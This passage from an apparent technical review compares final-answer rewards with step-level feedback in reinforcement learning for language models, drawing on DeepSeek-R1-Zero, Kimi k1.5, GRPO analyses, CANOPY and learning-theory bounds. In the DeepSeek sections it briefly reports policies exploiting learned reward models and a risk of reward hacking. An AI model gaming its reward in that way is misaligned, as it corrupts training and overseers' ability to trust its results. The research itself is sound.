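| Pass rate | Learner sees the answer | Learner hears pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
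| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

Pass/fail feedback is ahead at every pass rate above 50%, so it looks competitive on an ordinary scale. But progress from a very low pass rate is better plotted on a logarithmic scale if each tenfold improvement takes a similar amount of computation, as the regular gains from scaling up pretraining suggest. Four of the five tenfold steps between 1 in 100,000 and certainty then lie below a pass rate of 10%, where pass/fail feedback carries less than half a bit. This is a good reason not to train a language model from scratch on outcome rewards, but a weaker objection to using them after pretraining, which has already raised the model above the low pass rates on many tasks.

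### What a limit on information leaves open

Telling apart $2^k$ equally likely possibilities takes at least $k$ bits, so a reward limited in this way cannot teach a model a large body of facts that it has no other way of learning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates how little information whole training runs receive from rewards. A run on MATH with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each receives at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from outcome rewards without worked solutions, trained on 5.3 million attempts, and at one bit each its rewards would fit into less than a megabyte.

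If the rewards carry so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. On mathematics, even the smallest standard version, which adds about 3 million trained parameters to a model of 8 billion, did as well as training the entire model.

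In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total, in a model with 7 billion. Training with GRPO raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how relevant the bits are to the task. A worked solution contains much information, but training on it doesn't separate the parts that matter for the answer from the rest, so the model has to imitate the wording along with the reasoning. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit concerns exactly the result the trainer wants. Over repeated samples, the effects of features unrelated to success cancel out, while those of helpful features accumulate. The main reply to the bits-per-token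 comparison is therefore that most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any particular task, so a few bits about that task can help more than millions of general ones.

Part of the 15-point gain probably came from learning how to present an answer rather than from better reasoning, since the untrained model already scored 88% on GSM8K in another of their evaluations, with a different set-up. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training the 13 numbers raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

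In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic problems for 500 updates with four attempts each, so the rewards could carry at most 2,000 bits in total. The model had finished its main pretraining phase and answered 2.5% of the problems correctly before this training, which raised its accuracy by 79.5 percentage points on average. A much earlier checkpoint of the model, saved when pretraining had barely begun, gained only 0.4 points from the same training.

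Mao and colleagues also replaced the rewards with coin tosses, which carry no information about which answers are right. At one checkpoint, taken shortly after the model moved to more specialized training data, accuracy still rose by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve checkpoints from the same phase, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. These results are too erratic to make this a practical way to train a model, but the experiment shows that a limit on the information in the reward does not limit the improvement, because training can also make better use of what the model already contains. They make the same point about selecting the best of several finished runs, where a single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

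Comparisons of models before and after training suggest that the necessary changes are often small. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had untrained models write solutions and checked which token the trained version ranked highest at each position. The two versions disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and there the trained model's top token was nearly always among the untrained model's top five. Replacing just those tokens reproduced the trained model's accuracy, while random replacements did not help. Correcting every disagreement necessarily yields the trained model's own text, so the informative result is how few corrections were needed.

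So the information argument is right about what rewards can teach a model that starts from nothing, but it poorly predicts how much a capable model can gain from them. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning could make a model very capable in the areas a laboratory trains on, without the broad, unplanned gains that came with more pretraining. Every experiment above is compatible with this, since they all trained and tested on closely related tasks.

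### Choosing problems by pass rate

If very low and very high pass rates both yield little signal, the choice of problems matters a lot. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) compares several measures of the signal from a pass/fail reward, including $H(p)$ and the probability that a group contains both successes and failures. All of them peak at a pass rate of 50%, but the peak is broad. With groups of 16, at least 97% of groups contain both outcomes at any pass rate between 20% and 80%. That share falls to a little over half at a pass rate of 5%, and to 15% at a pass rate of 1%.

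Practitioners have arrived at similar ranges. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, recommends problems that the untrained model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time. In its programming examples, a capable model learns nothing more from easy sets such as HumanEval, while on some very hard sets of software repairs almost every attempt fails and training stalls immediately. Training on 4,578 problems of intermediate difficulty reliably improved a 14-billion-parameter model.

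Direct comparisons of pass-rate ranges are less clear. *QUBRIC* (2026) tried three ranges on open-ended questions, with a reward based on written grading criteria. Problems with pass rates of 20% to 50% gave the best results on two of three tests, and those with pass rates of 10% to 30% gave the worst results overall. But the harder range left only 3,500 training examples, compared with 8,000 for the best one, so having less data may explain the difference.

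Developers can filter problems at different points, and the timing affects how much compute they use. The simplest option is to measure pass rates once and discard problems with very high or very low rates, but the measurements become outdated as the policy improves. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes addressing this by filtering again between training stages to remove problems that had become too easy. DAPO, the GRPO variant, generates attempts first, drops groups whose scores are all the same, and continues until the batch is full. This keeps the filtering closely matched to the current policy but spends compute on attempts that are never used.

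Koyluoglu tested a third option, predicting which problems will give mixed results before generating anything. The method sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. During training, it estimates how varied each bin's current rewards are and draws mostly from the bins with the highest estimates. This removed 55% to 96% of the groups with uniform rewards. DAPO needed about twice as many attempts to reach the same accuracy.

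The final result improved less than those figures might suggest. The model started at 37.5% on held-out problems. Random selection raised this to 41.6% at best, and the predictive method to 42.9%. Avoiding most of the wasted groups therefore increased the gain from training by about a third, which is useful but suggests that all-fail and all-success groups were not the main limit on this model's performance.

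Strict filtering can discard many problems that the policy could learn from. For example, a problem with a 5% pass rate will show no success in eight attempts about two times in three, so a filter based on eight attempts will often remove it. Pass rates also change, so the predictive method returns to neglected bins from time to time. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from uniform to mixed results during training. The problem with the most varied rewards is also not necessarily the most useful one. The policy may learn more from a problem it has only just begun to solve than from one it has been solving half the time for weeks.

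### Why the starting model matters so much

Problem selection only moves attempts to problems the model already solves some of the time. If $p$ is exactly 0, selection can't produce a gradient, and if every problem in the set is far too hard for the model, there are no easier ones to select. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified task in which each example starts some number of steps from the goal. When all the examples start far away, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the distance. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that in the worst case, any training method limited to outcome rewards may need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the starting model.

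Because of the same exponential growth, a moderate improvement in pretraining can turn a problem that returns almost no signal into one well suited to outcome rewards. In the forty-step problem, raising the accuracy of each step from 0.80 to 0.90 reduces the share of groups of 16 attempts that all fail from 99.8% to 79%. At an accuracy of 0.95, the pass rate is 13% and only 11% of groups fail completely. *What Broke &amp; Why* therefore advises testing the starting model once before any reinforcement learning. If it scores near zero, the options are to train it on worked examples first, use a stronger model or pick another task. Hints and shorter versions of a problem can also raise the pass rate.

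Still, the pass rate doesn't fully measure what a model is ready to learn. Mao and colleagues compared two checkpoints of the same model that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After identical training with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

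## The argument that a final-answer reward is enough

Outcome rewards can only improve a model that already solves some of its training problems. By the end of 2024 several companies had such models, and the case against step-by-step feedback rests mainly on the results of training them with outcome rewards. People who make this case accept that a single score is noisy, but argue that nobody needs to score the steps if the starting model is strong, final answers can be checked reliably and the model gets enough attempts.

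### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known evidence is an experiment that DeepSeek released in January 2025 and *Nature* published in September. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Most developers would have trained it on worked solutions first. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human solutions restrict what a model tries and often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them.

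DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for accuracy, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with a key or running the code on test cases. The other was for using the tags correctly. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for outcomes or steps because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs.

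DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO for 10,400 updates, each using 32 problems with 16 attempts per problem. It capped attempts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and at 65,536 after that. Accuracy and response length both jumped when the cap rose.

On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition with numerical answers, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scores 37.8%, according to the supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). In the supplement's results on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the easier problems soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

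Some of the AIME problems could have been in the pretraining data, which ran to July 2024. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but this filter does not catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is a cleaner test because it took place after that date. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model DeepSeek built on the same base.

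The model also changed how it solved problems. Its responses grew steadily longer, although nothing in the reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly occurred early in training, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common in bursts after update 8,000. In one intermediate solution, the model stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and began to recheck its work from the start.

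Checking was not rewarded directly. It probably became more common because attempts in which the model caught its own mistakes ended in a correct answer more often, and correct answers were rewarded. The increase is good evidence that a final-answer reward can shape intermediate steps. The word counts overstate it, though, because longer responses contain more words of every kind, and the surge in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length cap. The model probably also had the habit already, since its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers that OpenAI's models had written. Whether training on a final-answer reward adds abilities or only strengthens existing ones is a separate dispute.

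R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single response, and its reasoning was hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the released model, the team first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, after which it scored 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning with answer checks and a small reward for keeping to one language raised the score to 74.0%, and later stages raised it to 79.8%. The later stages included learned reward models for general questions, but DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the last 400 updates because longer use risked reward hacking.

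The gains were also much smaller in software engineering, where R1-Zero solved 43.2% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and DeepSeek-V3 solved 42.0%. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each evaluation takes so long. R1-Zero is therefore strong evidence for outcome rewards on problems with quick, reliable checks, but little evidence either way on problems that take longer to check.

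### Kimi k1.5 and the value of a wrong turn

In the same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a similar approach in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). Its model also learned from a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer, without a value network, a process reward model or a tree search. When a correct answer could be written in many forms, a trained model checked it against the reference answer. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME and 96.2% on a 500-problem version of MATH, about level with OpenAI's o1.

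This was a less pure test than R1-Zero. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on a small set of long solutions that demonstrated planning, checking and trying alternatives, so its later use of those habits is unsurprising. The team also added a reward for shorter responses, excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, and discarded any problem whose answer the model could guess within eight tries without reasoning. The filtering matters because a final-answer reward reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a sound derivation.

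The report also argues against step-level credit. An exact value function would penalize a policy for making a mistake instead of taking a step that leads straight to the answer. Moonshot argues that the mistake can still be useful for training, because a policy that recovers from it learns to work by trial and error. If only the final answer counts, an attempt that recovers and reaches the right answer is rewarded as a whole, including the mistake.

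Suppose the chance of success is 50% before a wrong turn and 30% after it. The policy then corrects the mistake, which raises the chance to 90%, and goes on to succeed. Exact values give the wrong turn an advantage of −0.2, the correction +0.6 and the remaining steps +0.1 in total. A single score gives each of them +0.5. So exact values penalize the wrong turn, but they also reward the correction more than a single score does.

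Outcome rewards also discourage the wrong turn when averaged over many attempts. Of the attempts that take it, 30% succeed and give it +0.5, while 70% fail and give it −0.5, for an average of −0.2, the same penalty the value function gives. The argument therefore counts against graders that mark down every incorrect step, however easily the policy can recover, and against value networks that misjudge the chance of recovery, but not against exact values.

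Such misjudgments seem to be common. The *Nature* supplement notes that a long response often revises or contradicts its own beginning, which makes it hard to predict the reward from a partial response. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common setting that relies on value estimates for later tokens, but nearly caught up at a setting that uses the value network only as a baseline. *VinePPO* also found that value networks often fail to recognize which steps contribute to success, and suggests this is one reason methods that ignore individual steps do so well. If so, outcome-only training looks good partly because the usual alternative was poor.

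Newer value models may be better. The critic in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) writes out its reasoning before it gives a value. In one example, it rates a correct beginning at 0.6, then lowers its estimate to 0.1 when the policy wrongly dismisses a valid solution. In an example from *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) that directly addresses Moonshot's worry, the estimated value rises after the policy retracts a wrong answer of 1 and replaces it with 1/2. Both examples are hand-picked, but the second shows that a value model can give credit for a recovery.

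### Why the noise can average out

R1-Zero started with a 15.6% pass rate on AIME. If it had solved every training problem at that rate, only about 7% of its groups of 16 answers would have contained no correct answer. The real share was probably higher because problems vary in difficulty, but the model had successes to learn from right away.

DeepSeek's run also included 5.3 million attempts, in batches of 512. In the forty-step problem from earlier, a single attempt gives a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.014 for the effect of one step. If the same step mattered in every attempt, the ratio would be 0.33 for one batch and about 33 for the whole run.

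Most steps do not affect the outcome of every attempt. DeepSeek went through its training problems 1.6 times with 16 attempts each time, so the policy tried each problem about 26 times on average. That is far too few attempts to identify the decisive line in any one solution. Much of what the policy learned, such as substituting an answer back into the original equation, must therefore have been useful on many problems.

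Suppose half of all attempts include such a check, and it raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. In 26 attempts at one problem, the measured difference between attempts with and without the check has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, four times the real effect. With 1,600 attempts across many problems, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and the benefit starts to become detectable. DeepSeek's run produced that many attempts in just over three updates.

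This suggests that outcome rewards are much better at teaching general habits than at teaching steps that only one problem needs. They work well for mathematics competitions, where the same few dozen techniques recur, but averaging helps less with a long proof that depends on one unusual construction.

### Step-level credit inside GRPO

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that GRPO implicitly scores some individual steps, even though it appears to ignore them. It does so when several attempts in a group begin with exactly the same tokens.

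Suppose a model attempts a problem three times. Attempts A and B share their opening lines and then diverge, while C differs from the first token. Only A succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. GRPO gives every token of A an advantage of +1.41 and every token of B and C −0.71. The shared opening has the same gradient in A and B because its tokens and everything before them are identical. The two updates therefore partly cancel, and the net effect is the same as giving each copy the average advantage, +0.35.

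| Part of the group | Average reward of attempts containing it | Effective advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening shared by A and B | 0.5 | +0.35 |
| Rest of A | 1 | +1.41 |
| Rest of B | 0 | −0.71 |
| All of C | 0 | −0.71 |

When two attempts in a group share an opening and only one succeeds, the opening gets the same advantage as it would from a process reward of 0.5, the success rate of those two attempts. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight in the loss and that each batch is used for only one update.

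The result describes the ordinary GRPO update in a different way, so it does not make that update less noisy. Its practical importance depends on how much text the attempts share. A single different token ends the overlap, even if the reasoning is the same, and from then on each attempt is scored only by its own outcome. If two attempts have a 90% chance of choosing the same token at each position, they share about nine tokens on average. Even the longest overlap between one attempt and any of 15 others would be only about 30 tokens, which is negligible in a derivation of 10,000 tokens.

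Sullivan and Koller measured the overlap while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Some overlap separated the attempts into branches in 99.8% of the groups of six, but one extra token in common is enough to meet that test. The share of tokens inside common openings is more informative. It rose sharply as the model's accuracy leveled off and its responses became more alike. The implicit step credit therefore covers more text late in training, when the policy explores less.

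*TRACE* (2026) gives an example of what GRPO misses when attempts don't overlap. A search agent had already opened a page listing workshop fees by city. Instead of comparing the fees, it searched the page for the phrase "fees greater than", found no match and answered 0. *TRACE*'s method puts most of the blame on that search. GRPO would penalize the useful page visits as much as the search, unless other attempts in the group had begun with the same turns, word for word.

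The hidden scores can also have unwanted effects. If one excellent attempt shares its opening with two failures, the opening may get a negative advantage, which is counted three times because three attempts contain it. Sullivan and Koller divide each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, this change raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.4% to 55.8%. With the penalty, the average rose from 53.9% to 57.4%. A smaller Llama model improved in one setting and got very slightly worse in the other. The correction also makes the policy gradient's average less accurate, because common openings should count more often, so its benefit probably comes from encouraging exploration.

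### A judge that learned to find mistakes

Step-level skills can also emerge in a model that judges solutions rather than writing them. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a model problems with proposed solutions. The model wrote out its thoughts, labeled each step as valid or invalid and then gave a verdict on the final result. It received a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels.

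The models still improved. On ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none, a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training, and o1-mini scored 87.9. The improvement depended on written reasoning. A similar 4-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points when it reasoned before labeling, but only 0.7 when it had to label the steps directly.

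Fan and colleagues explain this with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information the judge's thoughts $Z$ contain about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what its initial reading $R$ of the solution provides. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ after that initial reading. The inequality subtracts the uncertainty associated with the judge's error rate $P_e$ and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the step labels were known. If a judge can reach accurate verdicts only by thinking, and the steps determine the outcome, its thoughts must contain information about the steps.

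The guarantee is fairly weak. If both outcomes are equally likely at first reading, the judge errs 10% of the time and the steps fully determine the result, the thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. Locating the first mistake among eight equally likely places takes three bits, so a judge could meet the bound by detecting that something is wrong without locating the mistake. Something like this seems to have happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose verdicts improved quickly while its ability to locate mistakes peaked early and then declined. A version first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 improved at both.

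Gains were smaller on agent tasks. Accuracy in finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average across three models, and one model got worse on one of the four task sets. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a looser link between steps and outcomes. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, even though no single step was clearly wrong. This limits the argument for outcome rewards on long agent tasks, because that argument relies on good intermediate behavior making success noticeably more likely.

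### CANOPY

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) disputes the view, held by many researchers, that outcome rewards stop working for agents. It attributes these failures to too little variation in outcomes and a policy that drifts during training, and argues that people have mistaken these two problems for a limit of sparse rewards.

They tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, often over dozens of turns. Hidden tests check the final state of the apps. Their method, CANOPY, gave a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-14B on only 90 tasks.

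They made more attempts at each task so that fewer groups would have uniform outcomes. At a pass rate of 5%, 34% of groups of 8 attempts contain both a success and a failure, compared with 81% of groups of 32. They used groups of 32 and kept the hardest tasks, which earlier work had dropped as harmful. Within about ten updates, no group failed on every attempt.

Drift is a particular danger with so few tasks, because the policy trains on the same ones repeatedly and its responses can become too uniform. CANOPY used each batch for only one update, so that the policy always learned from its current behavior, and added a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, the variety of responses collapsed after about 70 updates and progress stalled.

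The trained agent completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones, which put it at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. The untrained model averaged 32.4% and 19.7% with the same number of turns. Some systems built on much larger commercial models score higher, including one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that completed 89.3% of the standard tasks. When Pu and colleagues applied the same principles to a 9-billion-parameter model, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. In that experiment they also gave a small negative reward to attempts that produced no usable patch.

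To see which choices mattered, they changed one setting at a time and trained again.

| Change to CANOPY | Effect on standard tasks, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch instead of one | −17.4 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for drift | −7.0 |
| Hardest tasks removed | −6.0 |
| Averaging the loss by attempt, not by token | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for each test passed | −1.8 |

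Each row is a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance. The runs with groups of 8 also had a quarter as many attempts to learn from. But the large effects come from sampling and stability, as Pu and colleagues predicted.

Partial credit in the last row is the share of final tests that an attempt passes, so it is still one score for the whole attempt, not step-by-step feedback. CANOPY shows that outcome rewards can take a small model much further on long tasks than earlier results suggested. It doesn't test whether good step rewards would have reached the same level in fewer attempts than the roughly 259,000 used in the run.

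### Reinforcement learning at current scale

Companies now spend far more on this kind of training than DeepSeek did in 2025. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December lecture (Lambert, 2026), compares the GPU-hours that three models used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
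| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 4 |

Reflection AI made Beam and ran more than 100 million attempts, and Thinking Machines made Inkling 2 Small. The last ratio is an estimate, because Thinking Machines reported how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used. GPU-hours also exaggerate the shift somewhat. Reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours, because it spends much of its time generating text, which uses the hardware less fully.

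Lambert also shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, from early 2024 to late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%. He thinks reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories is now mostly about engineering, stability and throughput, and that the learning signal comes mainly from well-prepared data. This implies that he doesn't consider credit assignment the main obstacle.

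But heavy spending on reinforcement learning doesn't show that the rewards cover only final answers. According to Lambert, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and recent GPT models use a recipe that trains several specialist models and then combines them into one. The final model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities, so it gets feedback at every token, even if the specialists were trained with outcome rewards.

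Companies vary widely in what they disclose about their rewards. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their reward rules and many of their training settings. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), on a model for reasoning over long documents, describes a reward that combines simple rules with a language model's judgment. It also calls credit assignment unsolved, says that its fixes only stabilize training, and names token-level credit as a main goal for future work. OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, the model that started this line of work. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from around R1's release, reports little beyond team members' statements that they had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. The public evidence that final-answer rewards are enough therefore comes mostly from companies and researchers who publish their methods.

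## What learning theory says about end-only and step-by-step feedback

Few of the training runs above had a matching run with good step rewards, so they can't show how much harder it is to learn from a final score alone. Learning theorists have studied this directly by counting the attempts a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy when it sees a reward for every step and when it sees only the total. The difference depends heavily on which attempts are available to the learner.

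### Coverage

When a learner uses an old policy's attempts to judge a better policy, coverage describes how well those attempts represent the situations the better policy would meet. If the better policy often proves things by induction and the old one never did, no number of old attempts will show how well induction works.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two ways of measuring it:

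$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\text{new}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{old}}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{attempt}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\text{new}}(\tau)}{d^{\text{old}}(\tau)}.$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is the probability that a policy's attempt reaches situation $s$ and takes step $a$ there, and $d(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces the whole attempt $\tau$. A larger number means worse coverage.

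One version of the forty-step problem awards one point for each correct step, regardless of the others. The old policy gets each step right 80% of the time, and the new one always does. At every step, the new policy makes the right choice 1.25 times as often, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is 1.25. But it produces a perfect attempt about 7,500 times as often, so $C_{\text{attempt}}$ is about 7,500.

A learner that gets a reward for each step can estimate the steps separately, so it needs only step coverage. Jia and colleagues prove that a learner that gets only the total reward for each attempt doesn't need data on whole attempts like those of the better policy, although it would seem to.

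### Recovering step rewards from totals

Their method converts totals into step rewards. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the observed totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - \text{total}\Big)^2.$$

Any algorithm designed for step rewards can then use $\hat r$. If totals lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in a policy's estimated reward is at most a constant times

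$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $N$ the number of attempts in the data.

A two-step example shows why totals can be enough. The policy chooses A or B, then X or Y, and the first choice doesn't affect what X and Y are worth. In the data, A then X earns 0.7, B then X earns 0.4, and A then Y earns 0.5. B is therefore worth 0.3 less than A, and Y is worth 0.2 less than X, so B then Y earns 0.2, although no attempt in the data took that route. The totals don't determine how to divide the 0.7 between A and X, but every division gives the same predictions for complete attempts.

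In longer problems, the fitted rewards might be too high early in an attempt and too low later. These errors would cancel in the old data but might not in the new policy's attempts. The proof limits this danger by comparing all the routes to the same situation. What follows doesn't depend on the route, so later errors cannot offset early errors that differ between routes. If the early errors did differ, some fitted totals would be visibly wrong in the old data. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same for every common route to a situation that is common in the old data. Exceptions are rare in that data, and they occur at most $C_{\text{step}}$ times as often under the new policy.

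Jia and colleagues' upper bound on the number of attempts is $H^3$ times the bound for an algorithm that sees step rewards. For forty steps, that factor is 64,000. They suspect that it comes from their central lemma and leave open whether it is necessary. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) proves a related lemma that replaces the worst-case ratio with an averaged measure of mismatch, which can be much smaller.

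End-only feedback can still require more attempts, however. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs a problem in which one action at each step is better than the alternative by a small amount $\Delta$. The learner receives one random label per attempt, either 0 or $H$, whose average equals the true total. Getting one more step right raises the chance of the high label by only $\Delta/H$. Detecting that difference takes roughly $H^2$ times as many attempts as it would with an equally noisy label on the step itself, or 1,600 times as many for forty steps.

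### When the situation is the whole text

A language model chooses each token based on all the text so far. If the situation is defined as that entire text, each situation can be reached by only one route. X after A and X after B are then different steps, so the three totals in the example no longer determine the fourth. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in token-level training, step coverage essentially reduces to attempt coverage, because the last situation contains the whole attempt.

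If a better policy doubles the probability of 100 tokens in a 10,000-token attempt, it is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as likely to produce that attempt. With a coefficient that large, the bound guarantees nothing for any realistic amount of data.

Jia and colleagues note that even with step rewards, the number of attempts needed in the worst case grows in proportion to $C_{\text{step}}$. For language models, the theorem therefore means that end-only and step-by-step feedback are comparably hard to learn from, and both may be very hard.

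All-or-nothing marking leads to the same difficulty even if the learner ignores the wording. "Every step was right" can be written as a sum of step rewards only if the situation includes whether a mistake has already occurred. The old policy gets through step 40 without any mistakes only once in 7,500 attempts, so $C_{\text{step}}$ rises from 1.25 to 7,500.

These worst-case ratios assume that every text is unrelated to every other. In practice, two different proofs of a lemma leave a solver in much the same position, and a reward function that treated those positions as equivalent would let the routes merge again. The theorem's usefulness for reasoning therefore depends on how often different texts are interchangeable for the steps that follow.

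### Step scores that keep the same goal

Jia and colleagues also examine which step scores can safely serve as rewards. They consider the Q-function, which is the expected final reward if a policy takes a given step and then continues as usual. They also consider the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the expected final reward before the step. They prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as using the final reward. Using Q-values instead can lead to a worse policy.

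This is because each advantage is the change in value from one step to the next. When the advantages are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus the starting value, which is the same for every attempt. Q-values don't cancel, so a promising intermediate position earns credit in addition to the final reward.

In one counterexample, a policy goes left or right, then chooses between two options. The options earn 1 and 0 on the left, and 2/3 and 1/2 on the right. The scores come from a policy that goes left and always takes the worse option at the second step, so it earns 0 but would earn 1/2 if it went right.

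| Route | Final reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the better option | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then the better option | 0.67 | 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67 |

A policy trained on summed Q-values would learn to go right and earn only two thirds of the achievable reward. This matters because some process reward models score a step by how often continuations from it succeed, and that score is an estimate of a Q-value.

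The guarantee for advantages concerns the best policy and doesn't cover how fast training finds it. If the scoring policy never succeeds from an unfinished attempt, every advantage before the last step is zero, so the scores are the same as the outcome reward. Errors in the estimated advantages can also do more harm as the number of steps grows.

### When the learner collects its own data

Jia and colleagues' equivalence theorem applies to a fixed dataset, whereas GRPO and PPO generate new attempts as they train. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this setting that needs only totals. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of attempts it requires grows as

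$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best reward and $d$ measures how complicated the candidate reward and value functions are. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide for all the policies under consideration. The bound is within a factor of about $H$ of one for a comparable algorithm that sees step rewards. For text, $C_{\text{cov}}$ can again be huge. If the policies include every way of choosing tokens, it equals the number of possible responses.

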